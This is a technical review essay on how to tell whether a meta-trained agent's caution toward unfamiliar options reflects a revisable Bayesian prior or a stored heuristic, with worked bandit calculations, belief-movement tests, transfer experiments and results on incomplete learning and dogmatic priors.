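# Telling an internal cautious prior from a cached cautious heuristic in meta-trained agents

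## Cautious priors, cached heuristics and how meta-training can produce either

An artificial agent that learns from experience often has to choose between an option it knows to be safe and one it has never tried. Many trained agents choose the safe option, but for different reasons. An agent may hold something like a prior belief that unfamiliar options are often dangerous, which it can revise in light of evidence. Or training may have left it with a stored rule, roughly "when the scene has these features, hold back", which it follows regardless of the evidence. Both agents can make the same choices on the training tasks. After training, though, a long run of harmless outcomes should make the agent with the belief less cautious, but may not change the agent with the rule. If the feature that triggers the rule disappears, the agent with the rule may stop being careful altogether, whether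 or not there is danger.

The problem takes a fairly precise form for agents produced by *meta-training*, in which engineers train one agent with memory on many tasks from a single distribution, so that it learns to adapt within each task without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives about the smallest useful example. A program picked a coin with an unknown bias and tossed it ten times, while a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) forecast each toss. The program then cleared the network's memory and picked another coin. Training covered 100,000 such sequences, and after each batch of a hundred the training procedure adjusted the weights to improve the forecasts. After training, the weights were fixed, but the network still improved its forecasts from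 toss to toss on a new coin, because it stored what it learned about that coin in its memory.

The distribution from which the program picks its coins is the *task distribution*. It plays the part of the *prior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give to the possible coins before any toss. After some tosses Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*: multiply the prior probability of each coin by the probability that this coin would have produced the tosses, then rescale so that the total is one. A forecast comes from averaging over the posterior,

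P(next toss | history) = Σ P(coin | history) × P(next toss | coin),

and this average is the *posterior predictive distribution*. If all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start, it puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, so two heads in a row give 3/4. Only the counts enter. Heads-tails and tails-heads leave the forecaster in the same place, which makes the pair of counts a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the history that keeps all that matters for the posterior. Indifference to order is also the simplest example of a *posterior-update signature*, a measurable pattern that Bayesian updating produces and that an experimenter can look for.

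Different task distributions can have different ideal forecasters, but the difference can be hard to detect. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses both a uniform prior and a two-value prior, under which half the coins come up heads with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. After one, two and three heads in a row, the ideal forecasts are 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79 under the two-value prior and 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 under the uniform prior, which are too close to tell apart easily. After ten heads, the difference is clear. The forecast is 0.92 under the uniform prior but only 0.80 under the two-value prior, which can never produce a forecast above 0.8 because it rules out coins with a higher probability of heads.

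For an agent that acts, the unknown is the current task rather than a coin. The agent's *belief state* is its posterior over the hidden facts of that task, given everything it has observed so far. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) builds a safety method on the physical state paired with the belief state. It points out that the same physical state can carry different safety guarantees under different posteriors, so this kind of caution depends on what the agent has observed as well as on where it is.

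### Why the ideal solution behaves like a Bayesian

The statistics of the training data push the coin forecaster towards Bayesian forecasts, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it and it never sees a coin's bias. Coins that favor heads are more likely than other coins to start with two heads, so they are overrepresented among the training sequences that open this way, by exactly the factor that Bayes' rule prescribes. Across these sequences, the third toss comes up heads three times in four. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule".

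The usual training score for forecasts is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever then happened. Write p for the posterior predictive distribution after some history, and q for the network's forecast at the same point. Averaged over all the tasks and outcomes that could follow that history, the loss of q is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

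The first term on the right is the loss of the posterior predictive distribution, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise. After two opening heads, a forecast of 3/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 1/2 and 1.14 bits for an overconfident 0.95. Feder and Urbanke state the decomposition in this form, while Ortega and colleagues reach the same minimum through the cross-entropy of whole sequences. A network that reaches the minimum loss must therefore match the Bayesian forecast after every history that occurs in training.

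When the task is to earn rewards rather than make forecasts, the ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward under its belief state, including the value of what it would learn from the action. If the task distribution is known and small enough, an experimenter can compute this agent directly and use it as a *Bayes-optimal reference agent* to compare trained agents against. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, first tested the theory empirically this way and found that the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the reference agents.

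Reward is a less precise training signal than log loss, though, and this matters a lot for caution. Log loss rises slightly when a forecast is slightly off, whereas an inaccurate belief lowers reward only if it changes the agent's choice of action. If the safe option is the right choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%, an agent that puts the danger at 15% and an agent that puts it at 90% collect the same reward as long as both estimates stay above 10%.

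### Where the guarantee runs out

The log-loss argument concerns the lowest possible loss, which actual training may not reach. To reach it, the network must be able to represent the ideal forecaster, its memory must have room for the sufficient statistic, and training must find the optimum. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, worry less about expressiveness than about training, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the optimum, although in practice networks often come close.

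Coverage is probably the condition that matters most here. Each history contributes to the training loss in proportion to how often it occurs, so the decomposition above doesn't constrain the forecast for a history that never occurs. Ortega and colleagues note that how the network handles such inputs depends on how it happens to generalize, especially for sequences longer than those in training. For example, training on sequences of ten coin tosses doesn't directly determine the forecast for the thousandth toss. The problem is worse for an agent that acts, because its choices determine which histories occur. An agent that gave up on unfamiliar options early in training will have seen few histories in which they turned out well. To learn how it would respond to such a history, an experimenter has to supply *forced evidence*, observations that the agent's own choices would not have produced.

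The same procedure can produce heuristics when a network's capacity is limited. Binz and colleagues review two demonstrations. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, trained a network with a single hidden unit on problems of probabilistic inference. It reproduced familiar human errors, including conservatism (revising too little in light of evidence) and neglect of base rates. Binz and a different group of co-workers instead limited the number of bits needed to describe a network's weights. That network learned well-known shortcuts, using one feature alone when it was given the correct ranking of the features and weighting all features equally when it was given only the direction in which each one pointed.

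Such results can also arise without a small network. Dasgupta and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled how much people underreacted to the data, or to the prior, by changing the mix of questions. An inference rule learned on one mix of problems fits that mix and can be systematically wrong on others.

### Two explanations for the same caution

A *cautious prior* gives unfamiliar options enough chance of a bad outcome that a safe option looks better until the evidence shifts the odds. A Bayes-optimal agent has no separate dislike of uncertainty, so its caution has to come from these probabilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent as risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only the expected return, and ambiguity-neutral, meaning that it treats unknown probabilities as if it knew them. It is indifferent between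 a certain payoff of zero and an even gamble on plus or minus one. If it turns down an unfamiliar option, that is because the option has a lower expected value than the safe one under its current beliefs. Modified forms of meta-training can instill a real aversion to risk or to unknown odds, and an agent trained this way may be cautious without a pessimistic prior.

A *cached cautious heuristic* is a stored rule that maps features seen in training to a cautious action and does not combine evidence as a posterior would. Suppose an agent trains in rooms with two levers. The grey one always gives a small reward. The other has a new color in every room, and it sometimes gives a large reward but more often does damage. An agent with a cautious prior pulls the grey lever because the colored one has a poor expected value, while an agent with a heuristic pulls it because it is grey. In ordinary training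 rooms both agents pull grey at every step and collect the same reward, so the training score can't distinguish them. A subtler rule, such as "leave the colored lever alone unless it has given a reward twice", may also match the Bayesian choice in every history that training produced, then go wrong the first time the lever gives two rewards and then does damage five times.

Equal reward on the training tasks is therefore weak evidence about which explanation is right. Equal log loss is better evidence because it constrains the forecasts as well as the choices. But different mechanisms can produce the same loss, and Feder and Urbanke, who measured very close matches in log loss, still write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

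### What a test can support

A researcher who reports that an agent "has a cautious prior" could mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is the as-if claim, that the agent acts as though it had the prior. Its choices or forecasts match those of the reference agent, preferably on histories an experimenter chose because rival rules would produce different responses to them, as with the numerical update signatures in the next section. An as-if claim can be enough to predict the agent within the range of the test, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind the agent's behavior.

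The encoding claim is that the agent's internal states carry the posterior. Researchers test it with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity such as the posterior from the network's internal activations. They can also use *state-machine simulation*, which tests whether one agent's internal states map onto another's so that states and outputs agree. It is easy to overrate a successful probe, because decoding "only measures correlations between representations" (*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, 2025). The posterior is also a function of the history, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from the activations of a network that merely remembered every observation.

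The causal claim is that the encoded posterior produces the caution. The philosophy of representation has a similar distinction between encoding information and using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, one of which requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task. The natural test is an *intervention*, in which the experimenter changes an internal activation directly and checks whether behavior changes as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the activations that tracks the probability of danger. If the experimenter reduces the activation along that direction to almost nothing and the agent still refuses the unfamiliar lever, the encoding claim may still be true, but the agent's caution comes from somewhere else.

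### Is the difference only one of degree?

A good objection to the contrast between belief and stored rule is that even ideal Bayesian behavior can come from a stored rule. Ortega and colleagues describe the trained forecaster's updating as *amortized*. Training has already done the computationally demanding part of the inference, leaving a fixed function in the weights that takes the old memory and the new observation and returns a new memory and a forecast. The network never needs to multiply priors by likelihoods. The ideal coin forecaster also follows a stored rule, since it counts heads and tails and applies a formula. In some decision problems, the exact Bayes-optimal policy is to keep one running total and act when it crosses a threshold, which most people would call a heuristic if they saw it without the derivation.

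Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, give the objection a mathematical form. They studied two shortcuts for choosing between a pair of alternatives using several cues. Tallying counts the cues on each side and ignores how predictive they are, while take-the-best uses only the most predictive cue that distinguishes the alternatives. They prove that both are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of an infinitely strong prior. For tallying, the proof starts from a regression in which the direction of each cue is known and the prior pulls the cue weights towards zero. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink but their ratios approach one, so in the limit every cue counts the same whatever the data. As the prior gets weaker, the model continuously approaches ordinary regression. On 20 standard datasets, the intermediate settings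 predicted best. By analogy, "never touch anything unfamiliar" is the policy of a Bayesian who gave danger a prior probability of one, which no evidence can change under Bayes' rule.

Everything in a trained network is a stored rule, so asking whether its caution is one does not distinguish a prior from a heuristic. It is more useful to ask what the rule responds to, and over which range of evidence. Feder and Urbanke split Bayesian prediction into sufficient statistics, which the network must compute from the history, and a map from those statistics to a forecast, which the prior fixes. The weights may well implement both. Here, an agent has a cautious prior if its stored rule takes the sufficient statistic as input. Ten harmless outcomes then change the agent's caution by roughly the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes, regardless of their order or the lever's color. A cached heuristic instead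 responds to some feature that went along with danger in training, so the same ten outcomes change the agent's caution by the wrong amount or not at all.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with people, who can learn near-optimal choices by trial and error alone. A rote learner has to learn again whenever the task changes, whereas a Bayesian can combine a prior it already has with a new kind of evidence. Maloney and Mamassian proposed testing for this ability, called Bayesian transfer. Lin, Do and colleagues ran such a test in *Are we really Bayesian?* (2024). Their participants guessed where a coin had fallen into a pond, using five splashes and what they had learned about the thrower's accuracy. After practicing with some pairings of thrower and splash pattern, they met a new pairing and no longer saw where the coin had landed. Lin and colleagues measured how much each person's weighting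 of the splashes shifted. They compared this with the shift a Bayesian would make given that person's estimates of thrower and splashes, so that an inaccurate prior did not count as a failure. A score of one meant full transfer and zero meant none. In the first experiment, the averages were 0.59 for people who had practiced the pairings in separate blocks and 0.46 for people who had practiced them mixed together, a difference well within the noise. A second experiment varied only the splashes, and people did better with a new spread that lay between the ones they had practiced than with one outside that range. These results place people between full Bayesian computation and a rote rule.

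This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose an agent's prior odds are a million to one in favor of danger, and each harmless trial halves them. The odds will reach even after about twenty trials. An experimenter who stops after ten will see the agent refuse as steadily as one with a fixed rule, and so can't yet tell which kind of agent it is.

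## A calculation: one safe option and one unfamiliar option

How much good news should end an agent's caution depends on its prior, and in a small enough problem the answer takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option that always pays 0.5 and an unfamiliar option that pays 1 with an unknown chance θ and otherwise pays nothing. Each task has its own θ, which stays fixed until the task ends. On every trial the agent sees what the unfamiliar option paid or would have paid, whichever option it chose. It learns nothing extra by choosing the unfamiliar option, so it can simply maximize the next payoff. (An agent that sees only the results of its own choices has a harder problem, which the next section takes up.)

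During training, a program draws each θ from the Beta(2,6) distribution. In general, Beta(a,b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b), which is 0.25 here. Good options exist but are rare, and θ exceeds 0.5 in only one task in sixteen. Each success multiplies the density by θ and each failure multiplies it by 1−θ, so after s successes and f failures the posterior is Beta(2 + s, 6 + f), with mean

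(2 + s)/(8 + s + f).

This mean is also the expected payoff of the unfamiliar option on the next trial. The Bayesian agent compares it with 0.5, and we assume it takes the safe option if they tie. It declines the unfamiliar option at first. Four straight successes raise the mean to 6/12, which is a tie, and a fifth raises it to 7/13, so the agent switches to the unfamiliar option.

The "streak agent" instead uses a cached heuristic. It declines the unfamiliar option until that option has succeeded five times in a row, and accepts it from then on. When a history contains only successes, the streak agent makes the same choices as the Bayesian agent. On mixed histories, either agent can accept when the other declines.

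| Outcomes so far | Posterior mean | Bayesian agent | Streak agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/8 = 0.25 | declines | declines |
| 5 successes | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 | accepts | accepts |
| 4 successes, 1 failure, 4 successes | 10/17 ≈ 0.59 | accepts | declines |
| 10 failures, 5 successes | 7/23 ≈ 0.30 | declines | accepts |

A single failure ends the streak but barely changes the posterior. The Bayesian agent still counts ten early failures, even though they have no effect on the streak that follows them.

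Training rewards barely distinguish the two agents. After nine outcomes, they disagree in about 1.7% of tasks, and in most of those the posterior mean is so close to 0.5 that the choice barely affects expected reward. On the tenth trial, the streak agent earns an average of 0.0007 less than the Bayesian agent. The history that most clearly exposes the streak agent, ten failures followed by five successes, occurs at the start of about one task in 28,000.

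A better heuristic is harder to detect. The posterior mean exceeds 0.5 exactly when s − f is greater than 4. So as long as the safe option yields 0.5, a "lead agent" that accepts when successes lead failures by at least five makes the same choice as the Bayesian agent after every possible history. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to look at their forecasts or change something other than the outcomes.

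### Reordered evidence and empty evidence

As with the coin forecasts, only the counts matter to the Bayesian agent, because the likelihood is a product and the order of its factors doesn't change it. Seven successes and two failures can arrive in 36 different orders. The Bayesian agent accepts after all of them, with a mean of 9/17, while the streak agent accepts after only 18. With eight successes and one failure, the streak agent goes wrong only if the failure comes in the middle, which is one order out of nine. An experimenter who tried a single random order would probably miss this error, so it helps to work out where a suspected rule would fail before choosing the test.

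If an agent is indifferent to the order of outcomes, it isn't counting streaks, but the test rules out little else. The lead agent passes, and so does an agent that refuses forever. Sensitivity to order also doesn't always count against an agent. If the training options could turn bad partway through a task, a Bayesian would give recent outcomes more weight. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) explains that when each observation depends on the one before it, the ideal forecaster has to track the starting point and how often each kind of transition occurred. Two histories are then interchangeable only if they match on both.

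Evidence that is equally probable under every θ should not change the agent's estimate, because it multiplies the whole density by the same number, which rescaling removes. Suppose the agent learns the outcome from a display it knows is right only half the time. A reported success should leave the mean at 0.25. If the display is right 60% of the time, the report should raise the mean to 0.259, whereas a success the agent observes directly raises it to 0.333. An agent that merely counts the word "success" would react equally to all three.

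People seem to get this gradation wrong. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who makes both errors could react about correctly to evidence of medium strength, so one well-calibrated response proves little. An experimenter needs to test several strengths of evidence, including zero but not zero alone, because an agent that ignores all evidence responds correctly to uninformative evidence.

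### Beliefs that do not drift

A Bayesian agent can't expect its next piece of evidence to make it more cautious, or less. From a mean of 0.25, a success would take it to 3/9 and a failure to 2/9. It gives the success a chance of one in four, so the mean it expects to hold after the trial is

0.25 × 3/9 + 0.75 × 2/9 = 0.25.

The same holds for any Beta(a,b). The expected next mean is [a(a + 1) + ba]/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)], which simplifies to a/(a + b), the current mean. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

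An agent that revises fully after failures but moves only half as far as it should after successes has an expected next mean of 0.24. This small drop recurs from trial to trial, so the agent becomes steadily more pessimistic about options from its training distribution. An experimenter can check a neural network for such drift by copying its memory, feeding a success to one copy and a failure to the other, and averaging the two new forecasts, weighted by the probabilities the old forecast gave to success and failure.

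Nobody can copy a person's memory this way, so economists work with averages over many sequences of beliefs. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) used the martingale property to derive a test that works even if the researcher doesn't know what evidence the person saw. The person gives probability π to "yes" on a yes-or-no question. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in π, and *uncertainty* is π(1 − π). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. There is too much movement if a person keeps changing their mind without becoming surer, and too little if they become very sure with hardly any movement.

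In this example, the question could be whether the unfamiliar option is better than the safe one (θ > 0.5). The probability starts at 1/16. A success raises it to 37/256 and a failure lowers it to 9/256. Expected movement on the first trial is therefore 147/65,536, or about 0.0022, and the expected fall in uncertainty is the same. Over a whole task that ends by revealing the answer, expected movement must equal the starting uncertainty, 1/16 × 15/16, or about 0.059. Since movement is never negative, it can reach twenty times that amount, about 1.17, in at most 5% of tasks. An agent whose probability jumps from 1/16 to 0.9 and then back to 0.1 has moved by 1.34, so the experimenter can reject the Bayesian account at the usual 5% level from that sequence alone.

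The result also has a version for expected values, which suits an agent that reveals only its posterior mean. The expected movement of the mean equals the expected fall in posterior variance, and on the first trial from Beta(2,6) both are 1/432. The variance is essential here. Augenblick and Rabin prove in their 2019 working version that, without some information about scale, even the most erratic sequence of expectations could be what a Bayesian would normally report under some process.

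Different errors push the ratio of belief movement to uncertainty reduction in different directions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who raise either the prior odds or the weight of the evidence to some power before combining them. The signals were right 75% of the time, and the truth was revealed after twenty periods. The ratio was 2.44 with a power of 0.75 on the prior odds, which makes old evidence fade, and 0.73 with the same power on the evidence, which is underreaction. In real data on nearly 300 geopolitical events, the beliefs of more than three thousand forecasters moved about 20% too much on average. An algorithm's forecasts of baseball games moved slightly too little.

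An agent whose probability stays at 1/16 whatever happens passes the test, because it shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin accept this because a Bayesian may have missed a signal, but an experimenter diagnosing caution wants to detect a fixed refusal to learn. The test also passes an agent with the wrong model of where its evidence comes from, and it can't detect any error in an update that starts from a probability of one half. The averages must be taken over outcomes that occur at the rates the agent expects. If an experimenter forces a run of successes, a perfectly Bayesian agent becomes predictably more optimistic. For language models, the right rates are hard to determine because nobody knows the prior.

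An agent can pass the order test and still fail this one. *Divisible Updating* describes rules under which a person's actual belief is a distorted copy of a hidden "shadow" belief that follows Bayes' rule. Reordering the evidence doesn't change the shadow belief, so it doesn't change the copy either, but only the shadow belief is a martingale.

### A stronger prior with the same mean

An agent with a Beta(20,60) prior makes the same first forecast, 0.25, as one with Beta(2,6) and declines just as readily, but five straight successes raise its mean only to 25/85, or 0.29. It needs 41 straight successes before its mean exceeds 0.5, so, like the agent with million-to-one odds in the previous section, it can be mistaken for one that follows a rule for a long time.

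The speed of updating therefore indicates how strong a prior is, if the agent has one. Forecasts reveal more than choices do. After a single success, both agents still decline the unfamiliar option, but the Beta(2,6) agent estimates the chance of another success at 0.333 and the Beta(20,60) agent estimates it at 0.259.

If a network forecasts outcomes, an experimenter can also estimate its prior without giving it any evidence. Aswadi and colleagues had a trained transformer generate long sequences from an empty prompt, feeding each outcome back in as the next observation. The share of ones in each sequence is then a sample from the network's implicit prior. In the present example, the shares would average 0.25 under either prior, but their standard deviation would be 0.14 under Beta(2,6) and 0.05 under Beta(20,60). For a network trained on coins with a uniform prior, the recovered prior and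 posterior closely matched the exact distributions.

A strong prior also makes the coverage problem from the previous section severe. If the program draws θ from Beta(20,60), only about one task in 10^17 begins with 41 successes, so a trained network's response to such a run depends on how it generalizes from much less favorable histories.

### Changing the payoff

Suppose the safe payoff falls to 0.3 and the experimenter tells the agent. This is not evidence about θ, so the posterior should stay the same while the choice changes. The Bayesian agent still declines at first, because 0.25 is less than 0.3, but one success raises its mean to 0.333 and it accepts. The streak agent still waits for a streak of five successes. The lead agent also waits, although no sequence of outcomes could distinguish it from the Bayesian agent at the old payoff. After three successes and five failures, the Bayesian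 agent has a mean of 5/16 and accepts, even though failures outnumber successes.

Bayesian transfer tests a learner by changing one part of a problem and checking whether the learner adjusts immediately. Maloney and Mamassian (2009) proposed it in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, after showing that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian calculation can combine visual cues almost optimally. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* that a learner driven by reward can build a separate lookup table for each pairing of prior and evidence, and so weight both correctly without learning either distribution.

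The test applies to any of the three parts of a Bayesian decision: the prior, the likelihood (how probable each observation is under each possible state of the world) and the payoffs. Someone who stores these parts separately should be able to replace any one of them without practice.

Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, review experiments by Trommershäuser and co-workers that changed the payoffs after practice. People practiced touching a green circle on a screen within 700 milliseconds for several hundred trials. The experimenters then added a red circle that cost money to hit, in six different positions relative to the green one. The best place to aim depended on how widely a person's touches scattered. People aimed close to the best place, and their early trials showed no sign of gradual learning. People did worse when Wu and others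 removed the symmetry by using two penalty regions that cost different amounts, and their aim drifted back towards the line of symmetry. The earlier success may have come partly from a shortcut that happened to suit symmetrical displays.

Results with new likelihoods are more mixed. In experiments by Kiryakova and colleagues, people looked for a hidden octopus using eight dots scattered around its position. White and black octopuses came from different distributions, one narrow and one wide. After three blocks with small and medium scatter, the experimenters introduced dots with a larger scatter, which a Bayesian would trust less. Participants trusted them about as much as the dots with medium scatter. In a second experiment, the instructions mentioned that the two distributions differed in width, and people gave the dots with the new scatter less weight, but still far too much. A third experiment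 included every scatter from the start, so it required no transfer, but people still relied too heavily on the dots.

These results are a reason to interpret failed transfer cautiously. A person may fail because they store answers in a table or because they never learned the prior well enough to transfer it. An artificial agent can fail because the safe option's payoff was always 0.5 in training, so it was never rewarded for learning to read the payoff. In that case, ignoring a new payoff is weak evidence about how the agent represents θ. A fair test varies the payoffs in training and holds out some combinations of payoff and history. Even then, an agent may pass by interpolating between combinations it was trained on.

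Replacing the prior is even harder with a network. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, point out that ordinary meta-training fixes the prior in the weights, so changing it at test time requires retraining. They trained a transformer to take twenty example datasets as input before each new task, all from tasks with the same prior as the new one. Changing the examples effectively changes the prior. On regression problems with priors from the range used in training, the transformer's predictions closely matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian calculation that inferred the prior from the same examples.

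A related check, which Maloney and Zhang call a *comparison test*, needs no separate record of the agent's beliefs. It estimates the prior from behavior in two experiments and tests whether the estimates agree. Suppose an agent needs five straight successes to abandon a safe payoff of 0.5 and one to abandon a safe payoff of 0.3. Among Beta priors with whole-number parameters, only Beta(2,6) and Beta(3,7) fit both results, and under either one the agent should need eight successes to abandon a safe payoff of 0.6. If it switches after five again, that counts against the single-prior account.

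### What a lookup table can pass

A table of the right answers can pass any fixed list of tests, and this section's example is small enough to make that a practical concern. There are only 2,047 possible histories of up to ten outcomes, and a modest network could store a choice for each. With up to forty outcomes, there are more than a trillion histories, far too many to store this way. But a network that has learned to count needs only 861 entries, one for each pair of counts up to forty outcomes. By the previous section's definition, such a network does have a cautious prior over that range, but that doesn't tell us what it will do on the forty-first outcome.

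The remedy is to test on histories that the network can't have stored. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed tasks for this purpose in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. In one task, each sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping between twenty inputs and twenty outputs, and the network forecasts the output for an input it hasn't yet seen. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings, and training used only 100,000 sequences. A small transformer's forecasts on new mappings came within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 of the exact answer.

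That rules out the table, but the network could still be using a short rule. The exact answer in this task is to spread the probability evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared yet, which requires no knowledge of Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues also used a harder task, in which the network tracks a hidden state that changes at random. The transition probabilities are new in each sequence, and the exact answer requires a fresh calculation at every step. They trained the network on sequences of 20 steps and also tested it on 30 and 50, to distinguish a procedure it can keep applying from one that works only up to a fixed length.

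Another way to make histories new is to change the symbols. Relabeling them doesn't change a Bayesian's conclusions if it preserves the structure of the problem. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained transformers to infer whether a hidden function on sixteen symbols was a rotation, which shifts every number by the same amount, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. With ordinary numerals, the uncertainty in the forecasts was off by 0.12 bits on average. When the symbols took on new meanings in each sequence and a header gave their order, the error was 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger did no better. Transformers did handle changing symbols well when the task was to recognize functions that return the original input when applied twice, which requires no arithmetic.

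Dalal and colleagues attribute the failure to what the network can extract from the symbols. The same explanation could apply to a cautious agent that fails on new lever colors or very long histories. The agent may have a sound prior over the range it has encountered but generalize badly outside it. A test that combines familiar parts in a new way is easier to interpret. If the agent has encountered a safe payoff of 0.3 and histories of three successes and five failures, but never together, a wrong choice is hard to attribute to unfamiliar inputs.

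## When a cautious agent never gathers the evidence that would change its mind

In the previous section, the agent saw what reward the unfamiliar option would have given even when it declined. Most agents see only the results of their own choices. Such an agent learns nothing about an option it keeps declining, so its caution can last indefinitely, no matter how mistaken it is.

Suppose the numbers stay the same, with a safe payoff of 0.5 and θ drawn from Beta(2,6), but the agent now learns about θ only by trying the unfamiliar option. A first try costs 0.25 in expectation, because the agent gives up 0.5 for an option with a mean of 0.25. In return it gets information, and there is a limit to what that can be worth. An agent that knew θ exactly would take the unfamiliar option only when θ exceeded 0.5. Compared with always playing safe, its average gain per round would be

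∫ (θ − 0.5) × 42θ(1 − θ)^5 dθ = 5/1024 ≈ 0.0049,

where the integral runs from 0.5 to 1 and 42θ(1 − θ)^5 is the Beta(2,6) density. The gain is tiny because only one option in sixteen is better than the safe one, and those that are better beat it by only 0.08 on average.

If n rounds remain after the first try, the net gain from trying is at most 5n/1024 − 1/4. This is positive only if n is greater than 51.2, so the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't try when n is 51 or less. It won't try later in the task either, since its posterior will still be Beta(2,6) and fewer rounds will remain.

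The true threshold is higher, because a single outcome doesn't reveal θ. The first try fails three times in four, and with this few rounds left, a second try is then not worthwhile. After a success, a second try loses another 1/6, and even knowing θ exactly from then on would gain only 0.0124 per round. Working through both cases shows that a first try is not worthwhile when 96 or fewer rounds remain.

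### Twenty rounds of playing safe

In an episode of 20 rounds, the best policy is therefore to take the safe option every time, which earns exactly 10. An agent that tries the unfamiliar option in the first round earns at least 0.16 less on average, even if someone tells it θ immediately afterwards.

This policy needs no memory. An agent that holds a Beta(2,6) prior and would update it correctly earns 10, and so does an agent that has stored a single action and ignores everything it sees. Training on reward therefore doesn't favor the first kind of agent over the second. An experimenter couldn't tell them apart by watching a million episodes of free choice. The experimenter couldn't infer the agent's prior either, because playing safe is also optimal under Beta(20,60) and under certainty that θ is zero.

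Longer tasks can make exploration worthwhile. In the 2025 paper *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, agents trained only to earn reward learned to explore a three-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice among three options with unknown payoffs. They did better when the same bandit stayed in place for longer, and they didn't learn to explore at all when their memory was too short.

### Incomplete learning

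An optimal agent can stop learning even if the task never ends. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can find out only by charging different prices. It shows that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn which price is best. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains that it happens because experiments have an opportunity cost.

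*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which a seller keeps updating its beliefs but learns nothing. Under one demand model, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and under the other with probability 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both models put the chance of a sale at 0.5, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either model. A seller who gives the second model a probability of 2/3 and considers only the next customer maximizes expected revenue by charging exactly 1, and so charges 1 forever. The best price is 0.78 if the first model is true and 1.33 if the second is.

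Unlike that seller, Rothschild's is not shortsighted, but he does discount future income. Jacko (2019) stresses in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that the result depends on this discounting, because Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding optimal rule without discounting does lead to complete learning. In the present example, a discount factor of 0.98 per round makes the entire future worth 49 rounds, which is less than the 51.2 that a first try needs, so the agent never tries even if the task goes on forever. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, so longer episodes may not be enough to make a trained agent explore.

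### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a much more general result about AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that no computer could run. They show that AIXI may never discover a good option, even though its prior gives some probability to every computable environment.

The construction starts from any computable policy, however arbitrary, and an ordinary prior over environments. It adds an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2. (The weights needn't sum to one.) As long as the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation can favor either, and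 the posterior probability of the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.1, this probability is 10/11, so deviating is worth at most 1/11 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. The agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects doing so to be worth more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

For almost any stored rule, there is therefore a prior under which a Bayes-optimal agent makes the same free choices. The rule only has to be computable and never do too badly. But the two agents can behave differently after an experimenter forces one deviation. If the deviation earns any reward above zero, the Bayesian agent rules out the punishing environment, which gave that outcome a probability of zero, and stops guarding against it. An agent following the stored rule needn't change its behavior at all.

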